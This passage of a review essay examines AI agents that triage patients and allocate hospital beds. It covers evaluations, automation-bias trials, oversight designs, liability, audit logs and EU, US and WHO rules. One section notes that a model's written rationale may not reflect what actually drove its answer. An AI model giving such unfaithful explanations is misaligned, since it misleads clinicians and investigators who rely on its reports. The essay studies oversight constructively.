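*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, March 2026) timed clinicians on a similar task. It evaluates Sentinel, a single AI agent that triages the readings patients take at home with blood pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters and scales. Most of the researchers, including the lead author, work for AnsibleHealth, which built Sentinel. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had 21 tools to look up information such as medicines, earlier readings and clinical notes. It gave each reading one of four levels, from emergency (contact the patient within an hour) to not an issue.

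The test used 500 past readings from 340 patients and affected nobody's care. Three of six clinicians graded each reading without seeing the agent's answer, and the majority view served as the reference standard. All three clinicians gave different grades for 33 readings, which left 467 with a majority view.

Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies and 88.5% of the readings that needed action within a day. It over-triaged 22.5% of readings and under-triaged 8.1%. Of the 56 readings it labelled as emergencies, the majority classed only 23 as emergencies. A set of fixed thresholds caught more of the readings that needed action (98.1%), but it also flagged 41% of those that did not, compared with Sentinel's 14%.

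The clinicians worked from ready-made summaries, and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. At that speed, 200 reviews would take between 23 and 93 minutes, which fits easily into a shift. However, two clinicians grading the same reading agreed on its level only 59.7% of the time. When a clinician graded a reading twice, the grades matched in about three cases out of four.

To compare each clinician with the agent, the researchers used only readings on which the other two reviewers agreed. By that standard, the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel caught 39, though some readings are counted more than once among the 40. The clinicians had unlimited time, but they may have been less careful because no patient depended on the answer. Still, a hospital that relies on quick human review to catch emergencies an agent misses should first check how many its own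 staff catch.

Two physicians also re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. They first worked separately, and one gave a level at least as high as Sentinel's in 7 cases and the other in 11. After discussing the cases, they decided that none was a true over-triage. But both had read the agent's reasoning first, which may have swayed them. They did not re-examine the 38 readings that Sentinel rated too low.

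### Tools that staff already use

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues studied a tool that triage nurses used with real patients. The tool, which is not a language model, displays a recommendation on the nurse's screen. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press report on the study, nurses who had the tool were more alert to patients who needed critical care, such as surgery or admission to intensive care, and patients spent less time in the department overall.

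To judge how carefully nurses checked the tool's recommendations, a hospital needs to know how often they overrode it and who turned out to be right, not just whether stays got shorter. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10% of patients and nurses override it for 2%. Even if every override is correct, the nurses accept four out of five of its mistakes.

Company ties are also common in this work. Taylor co-wrote *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of a triage tool called TriageGO, and three of the other authors list Danaher Diagnostics as an employer or affiliation.

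The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses a telephone AI agent, Sage from Ellipsis Health, to collect details from callers and filter out non-clinical requests. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute would extend Sage to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). The projected saving is 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about 900 eight-hour shifts.

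Those hours are valuable if nurses spend them on sicker patients. But Yesil points out that sending fewer calls to nurses does not necessarily make decisions safer, because a slight fever can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. A patient might ring to move an appointment and mention the fever only in passing. In the pilot, 74 of every 100 calls did not go straight to a nurse. To judge safety, reviewers need to know how many of those calls included a symptom that a nurse should have heard about.

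None of this establishes that a multi-agent system is safe under human supervision. Taylor's tool gives nurses one recommendation from a conventional model, Sentinel is a single agent tested on old data, and the Duke figures measure workload. In a team of agents, the reviewer may see a recommendation that looks sound but rests on an error in a summary another agent wrote several steps earlier. None of these projects tested whether clinicians would find such an error. More rigorous trials of agents are still being planned in at least one field, heart failure care. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* announced a consortium to run them.

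### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Requiring a clinician's approval does little to prevent omission errors, because if the agents never raise the possibility of a clot, for example, the nurse has no recommendation to reject.

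The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
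|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real systems may be wrong less often than that, but rarer errors could be even harder to catch, since reviewers get used to agreeing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

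Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

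The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap could come partly from losing good advice and not only from being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided performance, and wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to well below that level. The review also notes that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. This is a concern for multi-agent systems because checking a recommendation properly can mean reading the output of every agent that contributed to it.

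Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial used an early model by today's standards, and newer ones would probably widen that gap.

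Adding human judgment to a good forecast may not help much. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports on a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. More than 500 nurses and a statistical model predicted at triage which patients the hospital would admit. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve its accuracy. However, predicting admission is a narrower task than judging urgency, and a nurse who examines the patient may notice things that matter for urgency but not for admission.

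A reviewer's value is the number of errors they correct minus the number they introduce. Suppose 20 of the 200 recommendations in a shift are wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of these but wrongly changes 5% of the 180 correct ones removes 10 errors and adds 9. After 400 minutes of review, the department has one fewer error. The review could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were the dangerous ones.

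### What staff expect

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviews were mostly about expectations, because few hospitals use agentic AI yet. The participants volunteered, so they may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

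Clinicians expected to hand over tasks but remain responsible for them. One physician said that if something went wrong, "in the end it's still me who is responsible", even if the system had made the decision. Nurses said that a patient harmed by an agent's mistake would come to them about it. The next section covers how the law divides that responsibility.

Many also doubted that agents would reduce their work overall. One nurse, who expected to spend the time watching the system instead, said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Mache and colleagues call checking, correcting and managing what an AI system does "second-order workload". Another nurse worried about never feeling finished, because the agents would keep working in the background after the nurse's own tasks were done. An evaluation of hours saved, like the one at Duke, could miss this extra work unless it also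 counts the hours staff spend checking.

The participants were fairly comfortable with agents that handle scheduling, paperwork and coordination, but more wary of delegating clinical tasks that involve risk or uncertainty. Triage and the allocation of scarce beds are such tasks. To stay in control, the participants wanted to know why the system had acted, what they could do if they disagreed, and which actions would always need a person's approval. They also asked for training, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice.

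### Showing doubt and disagreement

Showing clinicians which recommendations are doubtful might help if they accept wrong advice because it looks as certain as correct advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

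One group saw only the recommendations. The other group first learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, then saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating averaged the scores that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

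This trial is the most direct evidence that showing doubt helps, and a multi-agent system could produce a similar signal with little extra work, since it already has several agents that may disagree. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial tested both cues together, so either one might have produced most of it. The trial also used written cases, which leave out the interruptions of a real department.

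An average can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 90, 90 and 30 from three models average 70, the same as three ratings of 70. The low score might come from the only model that took the oxygen reading into account, so it would be better to show the reviewer that score and the reason for it. The signal also fails when the models make the same error. A wrong recommendation would then get a green light, and the reviewer might check it less closely than if there were no light.

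Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Their format seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in radiology. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, physicians did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. For triage, this might favour showing the answer to each of the ESI's questions rather than a level with a list of possible causes.

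### Asking for the clinician's view first

Nurses can be asked to record their own triage level before they see the agents' recommendation. A nurse who has already written down level 2 then has a reason to pause if the agents recommend level 3. The evidence that this helps is limited. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after using an AI chatbot than before, but that improvement reflects the chatbot's contribution and doesn't show the effect of answering first. To test whether answering first protects people from bad advice, researchers would need to give wrong advice to two groups, only one of which had answered beforehand.

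There is some reason to worry about AI advice that arrives while physicians are still gathering information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, tested a system that gave such advice and found a sign of over-reliance.

Judging first also takes time. If it adds one minute to each two-minute review, 200 reviews take 600 minutes, which is two hours longer than the shift. A hospital would probably have to reserve this step for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who gets the last intensive care bed.

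### Reviewing a sample

Clinicians can reduce the workload by reviewing a random sample of the recommendations. Reviewing 20 of the 200 takes one clinician 40 minutes. No trial seems to have tested whether this makes patients safer, but simple probability gives a rough idea of its benefits and limits.

If 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains one of them on average, and on about one shift in three it contains none. The other errors go through unchecked, so sampling is a poor way to protect patients on that shift, but it is more useful for estimating the system's error rate. After 30 such shifts, the clinician has reviewed 600 recommendations. An error rate of 5% in that sample would put the true rate between roughly 3% and 7%, provided the clinician recognises every error.

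Detecting rare errors requires larger samples. If Duke's nurses listened to 300 randomly chosen calls that the agent had diverted from them and found no missed urgent symptoms, the true rate of missed urgent symptoms could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). For a service that diverted 100 calls a day, that would mean up to about one missed patient a day.

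Hospitals cannot tell from a sample whether reviewers are approving whatever they see. To test this, they could borrow a method from the automation bias trials and add a few invented patients with known errors to the review queue. Software would need to keep these patients out of real orders and bed assignments. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be a direct estimate of how much protection their approval gives.

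## Responsibility, records and regulation

In a hypothetical case, the patient with the swollen leg tells an intake agent that the leg has hurt since a long drive and that climbing stairs now leaves them breathless. At rest, their pulse is 96 and their oxygen saturation is 93%, so neither reading triggers the ESI's safety check. The intake agent's summary mentions the leg and the drive but omits the breathlessness. A triage agent reads the summary and assigns level 3, although the full account would probably have led to level 2. An allocation agent then gives the only free monitored bed to another patient, who is at level 2. A nurse sees a plausible level and acceptable readings, and approves both decisions. Two hours later, the patient collapses in the waiting room because a clot has reached the lungs.

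At least four parties contributed to this outcome.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent team | Each agent's instructions, what one agent passes to the next, and the automated checks | How often summaries lose important symptoms, if it tested for this |
| Supplier of the underlying model | The model's training, its published limits and the timing of updates | That the model sometimes leaves out details, but nothing about this patient |
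| Hospital | Whether to use the system, how many nurses review its output, and what they see | The local error rate, if staff checked a sample of cases |
| Nurse | The final approval | The level, the readings and the summary, but not the missing symptom unless the screen showed the patient's own words |

The nurse had the last chance to stop the error but very little information about it. The supplier knew the model well but had no say in how the hospital reviewed its output. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them controls it enough to bear the blame alone. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, applies the idea to teams of agents and warns of a "responsibility gap", in which a harmed patient has no clear party to hold to account. Part of its argument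 is that negligence law generally holds people liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and interacting agents may behave in ways that nobody programmed or saw in testing.

Somebody could have measured how often the intake agent fails, even though nobody could have predicted that it would fail this particular patient. The argument that the failure was unpredictable therefore seems weaker here than it first looks. If the agent drops an important symptom for 1 patient in 500, a department with 200 patients a day has about 12 such omissions a month. A developer who compared 3,000 summaries with the original accounts would expect to find about six, so failing to check would be ordinary carelessness.

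The case is harder if the developer and the hospital did look for omissions. They might have accepted 12 a month because nurses working alone missed more. Everyone may then have acted reasonably, even though the patient collapsed.

### Could the hospital answer for all of it?

One reply is that the patient shouldn't have to work out which agent erred. The hospital chose the system and decided how to staff it, so it could be liable for the whole system's errors and then recover money from the developer or supplier under its contracts. The patient would have only one party to sue, and the hospital would have a strong reason to test what the agents pass to one another. Xie and colleagues suggest treating such systems more like autonomous staff than passive tools, and many legal systems already make hospitals liable for negligent employees.

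The comparison with staff is imperfect because an employer is usually liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but the law does not treat software as capable of negligence. If no person was careless, there is no negligence for the hospital to answer for, so the proposal needs a rule that makes hospitals liable without fault. Such a rule might discourage small hospitals from using these systems, since they have little power to negotiate with suppliers and may never recover the damages they pay.

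Even then, the patient would have to prove that the error caused the harm, and a shortage makes this difficult. With the correct level, the hospital would have had two level 2 patients and one bed. If each patient had an equal chance of getting the bed, and the bed would have prevented the collapse 60% of the time, the omission deprived the patient of a 30% chance of avoiding it (0.5 × 0.6). Some legal systems compensate people for a lost chance, but a court that asks whether the error *probably* caused the collapse would reject the claim.

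Splitting liability by task has a different weakness, because it may not cover the hand-offs between agents. Xie and colleagues describe shared-liability models in which vendors answer for technical accuracy within stated limits and clinicians keep final authority over clinical judgments. In the example, the triage agent gave a defensible level for the summary it received, and the nurse approved a level that was consistent with everything on the screen. The symptom was lost in a hand-off between agents, so a contract would need to assign responsibility for that step.

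Making the hospital answerable therefore works best as a way to compensate patients. It does not identify the fault, and a professional regulator could still investigate the nurse.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give European patients another way to seek compensation for harm caused by software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court would still have to decide whether an agent that omits a symptom for 1 patient in 500 is defective.

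### What the ethics review documents

Xie and colleagues searched three research databases for work published from 2022 to 2025. They found 115 records and kept 21 articles, eight of which were themselves reviews. They identified seven problems in the 21 articles, but the evidence for these problems is uneven.

| Problem | Evidence reported | What the review predicts or fears |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity that builds up across agents | Mostly arguments from how the systems work | Even developers may be unable to reconstruct a decision |
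| Errors that spread and are hard to attribute | Mostly arguments from how the systems work | Patients may have no effective redress |
| Clinicians' dependence on AI | In one study, users credited the system with successes and blamed themselves for failures | Clinicians may lose skills |
| Weaker human oversight | Users of team-like AI misjudged how confident to be | Approval may become a formality |
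| Privacy and security | Mostly arguments about data flows | More exchanges between agents may mean more leaks |
| Patient autonomy and consent | Most patients in work on robotic surgery did not know that the system had autonomous features | Agents may steer patients towards certain choices |
| Lost context | Reports of generic advice in rehabilitation medicine | Agents may overlook what matters to an individual patient |

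The review does not link any of these findings to a team of agents that triages patients or allocates beds, and a surgical robot is a very different technology. The misread specimen label in MedAgentAudit is more direct evidence of the spread of errors than anything in the table. The finding about blame is the most relevant to the nurse in the example. It fits the German interviews, in which clinicians expected to remain responsible for decisions they had handed over.

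The review drew on academic articles and did not search for court judgments or hospital incident reports. Its claim that there is a responsibility gap rests on legal and ethical argument, so it can't show how often injured patients have failed to find someone to sue. There seems to be little case law on how a court would divide liability among the parties in the example.

### A record that can reconstruct the decision

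An investigator first needs to know what happened, whoever is responsible for the harm. Xie and colleagues set out a minimum record for every decision or recommendation an agent makes: the agent's identity and role, its input, its output, its confidence, which agent used the output, and whether the case was escalated or a human overrode it. In the example, this record would locate the fault quickly, because the breathlessness appears in the intake agent's input but not in its output.

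To judge the rest of the case, an investigator would need more than that minimum.

| What to save | Entry in the example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | The patient's own words and the time of each reading | Whether the system ever had the symptom |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions and rules behind each agent, and anything in its memory | Whether an update came just before the error |
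| Messages between agents | The summary without the breathlessness | Where the information disappeared |
| Dissent | Any agent that proposed level 2, and why the team chose level 3 | Whether a correct minority lost |
| Checks | Each rule and audit that ran, with its result, and any that failed to run | Whether a check missed the error or never saw it |
| Allocation | Every patient considered for the bed, their levels and the objective weights | Whether the patient would have got the bed at level 2 |
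| Human action | What the nurse's screen showed, for how long, and what the nurse did | Whether the nurse had a real chance to notice |

The allocation entry contains other patients' data, so the hospital would have to restrict who can read it. But without the entry, nobody could tell whether the wrong triage level changed who got the bed.

The hospital must save outputs when the agents produce them, because running the case again may give a different answer, as it often did with *TriAgent*. Dinc and Ardic warn in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that continuous adaptation without oversight can make an agent's behaviour harder to reproduce and complicate accountability. They recommend logging the results of an agent's self-evaluation and tying them to update policies set in advance. A hospital that rents its model should also ask how long the supplier will keep old versions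 running.

The log needs protection from later changes. Researchers have proposed cryptographic signatures and blockchains for this, but Xie and colleagues accept that a simpler log can be adequate if its design prevents modification. The EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Patients often have years to bring a claim, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before anyone complained.

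### Why a written rationale may not show the cause

The triage agent in the example might write that the patient is level 3 because the readings are acceptable and the patient needs two resources. This rationale is useful because a nurse can check it against the record. But a model can generate a sensible rationale for an answer that something else influenced. If the words "frequent visitor" in a summary led to a less urgent level, as they did in some of the comparisons described earlier, the rationale might not mention them. When a statistical model sets the level and a language model writes the explanation, the language model may have no information about how the level was calculated.

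*Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 1,000 records and found nine studies of healthcare agents with explicit explanations. All nine systems produced verbal explanations, typically step-by-step reasoning, and most also cited guidelines, research or other retrieved evidence. Few measured which inputs had driven the model's output. None of the studies reported prospective use in clinics, and few described structured human oversight.

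An investigator can test the cause more directly by changing one input and running the saved version again. Suppose the triage agent assigns level 3 in 18 of 20 runs with the original summary, but level 2 in 17 of 20 runs when the missing breathlessness is added back. The omission then very probably changed the level, regardless of the stated rationale. To find out whether it also changed who got the bed, the investigator would have to rerun the allocation agent with the corrected level.

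### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, postponed them. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

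Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore install a multi-agent triage system in 2027 and remain exempt for years. Updates to the underlying models might end the exemption, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. Developers must generally make sure patients know when they are talking to an AI intake agent.

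The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) list as high-risk, for example, a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making clinical assessments or diagnoses. A tool that does assess patients may also be a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the draft as applying both the Annex III rules and the high-risk rules for medical devices to such a tool. The draft is less clear, because one passage seems to reserve the Annex III rules for triage systems that are not medical devices. Which rules apply could change a developer's deadline by eight months. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

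The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definitions are broad enough to cover them. Under the draft guidelines, linked agents count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a developer could not avoid the rules by dividing one triage decision among several small agents. The intake agent turns speech into structured notes, which is the sort of narrow procedural task that the Act can exempt, but it would lose the exemption because its summary shapes the triage level.

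The European Commission's guidelines place appointment scheduling software, and software that estimates healing times to manage rooms and beds, outside the emergency category. A stand-alone forecasting agent would probably be outside it too. The guidelines give no example of an agent that chooses which of two emergency patients gets a bed, but such an agent would probably count as high-risk if it belonged to a linked triage team. It might also count as high-risk under the category for essential public services, where the Commission lists software that prioritises scarce home-care hours. The last bed in a public hospital seems at least as essential as those hours, but the Commission does not list it.

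**Human oversight.** A system stays in the high-risk class even if a nurse must approve its output. Once the duties apply, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The nurse in the example could have overridden the triage level but had no way to know that the summary was incomplete. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a trained nurse 30 seconds per case might satisfy the wording of that duty while providing little protection.

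According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a hospital can take on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An example of the last case would be a hospital that turned a general office assistant into a triage agent.

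If a supplier presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude those uses if the supplier's marketing promotes them.

### The United States

In the United States, regulation depends largely on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. An intake agent that advised patients directly would fail the third condition.

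The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Time-critical advice has trouble meeting the last condition, because a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review the basis for the advice. Much emergency triage is time-critical, so it would often be hard for a triage agent to qualify for the exemption. In the example, even unlimited time might not have helped the nurse, because the summary hid part of the basis.

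The guidance deals with individual software functions and has no separate test for errors that arise between agents. A developer could show that the intake, triage and allocation agents each work well alone and still know little about how often a symptom is lost between them.

Bed management largely falls outside device regulation. The same Act excludes software that supports hospital administration, including admissions, appointment schedules and inventory. This exclusion probably covers a forecasting agent that predicts tomorrow's admissions or orders supplies. It might not cover an agent that ranks patients by clinical severity to decide who gets a bed, because that goes beyond administration.

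### World Health Organization guidance

Governments can adopt or ignore the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on AI for health. According to Xie and colleagues, the WHO calls for transparency, human autonomy, equity, algorithms that people can audit, protection of patients' rights, and continued evaluation once a tool is in use. The WHO also acknowledges that liability for harm from AI is complicated.

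These principles concern AI for health in general, so they can apply to a team of agents and to bed allocation as readily as to a single diagnostic product. But because they are so broad, they don't specify whether transparency requires a hospital to save the messages between its agents or list the patients who did not get a bed. Where regulators have little capacity to write and enforce detailed rules, a health ministry could require these records in its purchasing contracts and refuse to buy any system that cannot produce them.

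## Evidence from low-resource health systems

A brief search found no prospective test of a multi-agent AI system for triage or allocation in a low- or middle-income country. The search consisted of one query of the preprint server arXiv (from June 2025) and one of the medical database PubMed (from January 2025). It left out trial registries, news reports and Chinese hospital trials, so such a test may exist. A health ministry thinking of buying a multi-agent triage system may therefore have no evidence of how one performed in hospitals like its own.

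A low-resource health system is short of staff, equipment, money, data or connectivity. The most relevant work from such systems is one multi-agent design, three projects that tested part of the task in working clinics, and one proposal. The table lists them roughly from most to least relevant.

| Project | Several agents | Triage | Allocation | Patient outcomes | Low-resource site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
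| AI team for Chinese hospital groups | Yes | In the design | In the design | No | Partly |
| Smart Triage, Kenya and Uganda | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Consult, Kenya | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine distribution, Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated triage in emergency departments | No | Proposed | No | No | Proposed |

### A design for Chinese hospital groups

China's medical consortia link large hospitals with smaller hospitals and clinics, which refer patients to the large hospitals and take them back afterward. *Fight for the People's Health* (Bian, Luo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents for such a consortium. A planning agent splits each request into subtasks, other agents work on them separately, and a main agent assembles the answer using ERNIE X1 Turbo, a Chinese language model. The team would direct patients to a suitable hospital and department,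 help doctors with treatment plans, forecast patient numbers and bed use, and draft plans for beds and staff.

The paper proposes a platform for triage, forecasting and allocation that had not yet been built. The abstract credits the platform with better decisions and more efficient use of resources, but the results section describes scenarios and says that consortia and the government "will" build the system. In the paper's formulas, the main agent picks the answer that is most coherent, complete and medically relevant. This is an odd goal for dividing beds, because the formulas don't weigh one patient's need for a bed against another's.

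The site is only partly low-resource, because the coordinating software runs in the leading hospital's data centre. Smaller clinics run lighter agents and keep their own data, which is good for privacy, but a clinic that lost its connection would presumably lose access to the planning agent.

### Digital triage of children in Kenya and Uganda

Many hospitals in poorer countries still see children in order of arrival. Smart Triage instead prioritizes them with a tablet app, whose statistical model uses nine variables to estimate how likely a child is to need admission. Fixed danger signs can raise the child's priority regardless of the model's estimate. The family gets a red, yellow or green lanyard with a Bluetooth tag, so that staff can track the child through the hospital on a dashboard.

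*Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) compared a hospital that used the app with one that did not in each country, between 2020 and 2022. The analysis included 5,331 children at the two Smart Triage hospitals and 6,032 at the other two, along with 6,784 from an earlier baseline period. The main outcome was the time from arrival to the first intravenous antibiotic or similar drug, which is critical in sepsis. The Smart Triage hospitals also received staff training and weekly performance reports, so the study cannot separate the effect of the app from that of the training and reports.

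In Kenya, the fitted time fell from 171 to 73 minutes over the implementation period, while at the comparison hospital it rose from 239 to 289. Most of that fall reversed a 74-minute jump that occurred when the app was introduced, during a December holiday when staff were scarce. The median for the whole implementation period was 123 minutes, slightly longer than the 115 before it. In Uganda, there was no significant difference between the hospitals.

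Deaths within seven days fell from 29 of 2,856 children to 10 of 3,428 at the Kenyan hospital, and from 11 of 1,408 to 4 of 1,903 at the Ugandan one. Ansermino and colleagues report the Kenyan change as a 25% reduction, but their counts imply about 70%. The numbers of deaths are small, and admissions at the Kenyan hospital nearly halved over the same period, so the later children may have been less ill. Ansermino and colleagues also advise caution in interpreting the deaths.

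### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the electronic record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious error, and the officer must acknowledge it before going on. The tool ran on GPT-4o in both studies below. It is a single model and does not assign triage levels or allocate resources, but the patient data on it are the best for any language-model tool in this group.

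The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had assigned at random to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error.

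The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could lower the error count without changing the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

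*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed almost immediately. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had an adverse event. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI.

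Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the result. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, whom triage is meant to identify.

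A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated about 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a benchmark of Nigerian fever cases, cites an evaluation in 16 Kenyan facilities where 7.8% of the AI's recommendations were actively harmful. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts in the trial, and the panel considered their response justified in 28.4% of cases. Sound advice that clinicians didn't fully follow was much more common than bad advice.

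Penda also has data more directly about triage. *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review by the global health nonprofit PATH, describes 1,469 encounters in which researchers compared AI triage recommendations with clinicians' decisions and national guidelines. Agreement was 89% for routine cases and 76% for complex ones, and most mismatches came from incomplete entries in the record. The review calls this a clinical trial but later describes it as a retrospective analysis, so the comparison probably provides little evidence of what would happen if staff acted on the recommendations.

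### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but deliveries come once a quarter, and some clinics used to run out while others had a surplus. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool they built with the government to divide the national stock. A standard prediction model first estimates how much of each medicine each facility will need. An optimiser then searches for the division that leaves the least expected demand unmet, and district pharmacists can change the result.

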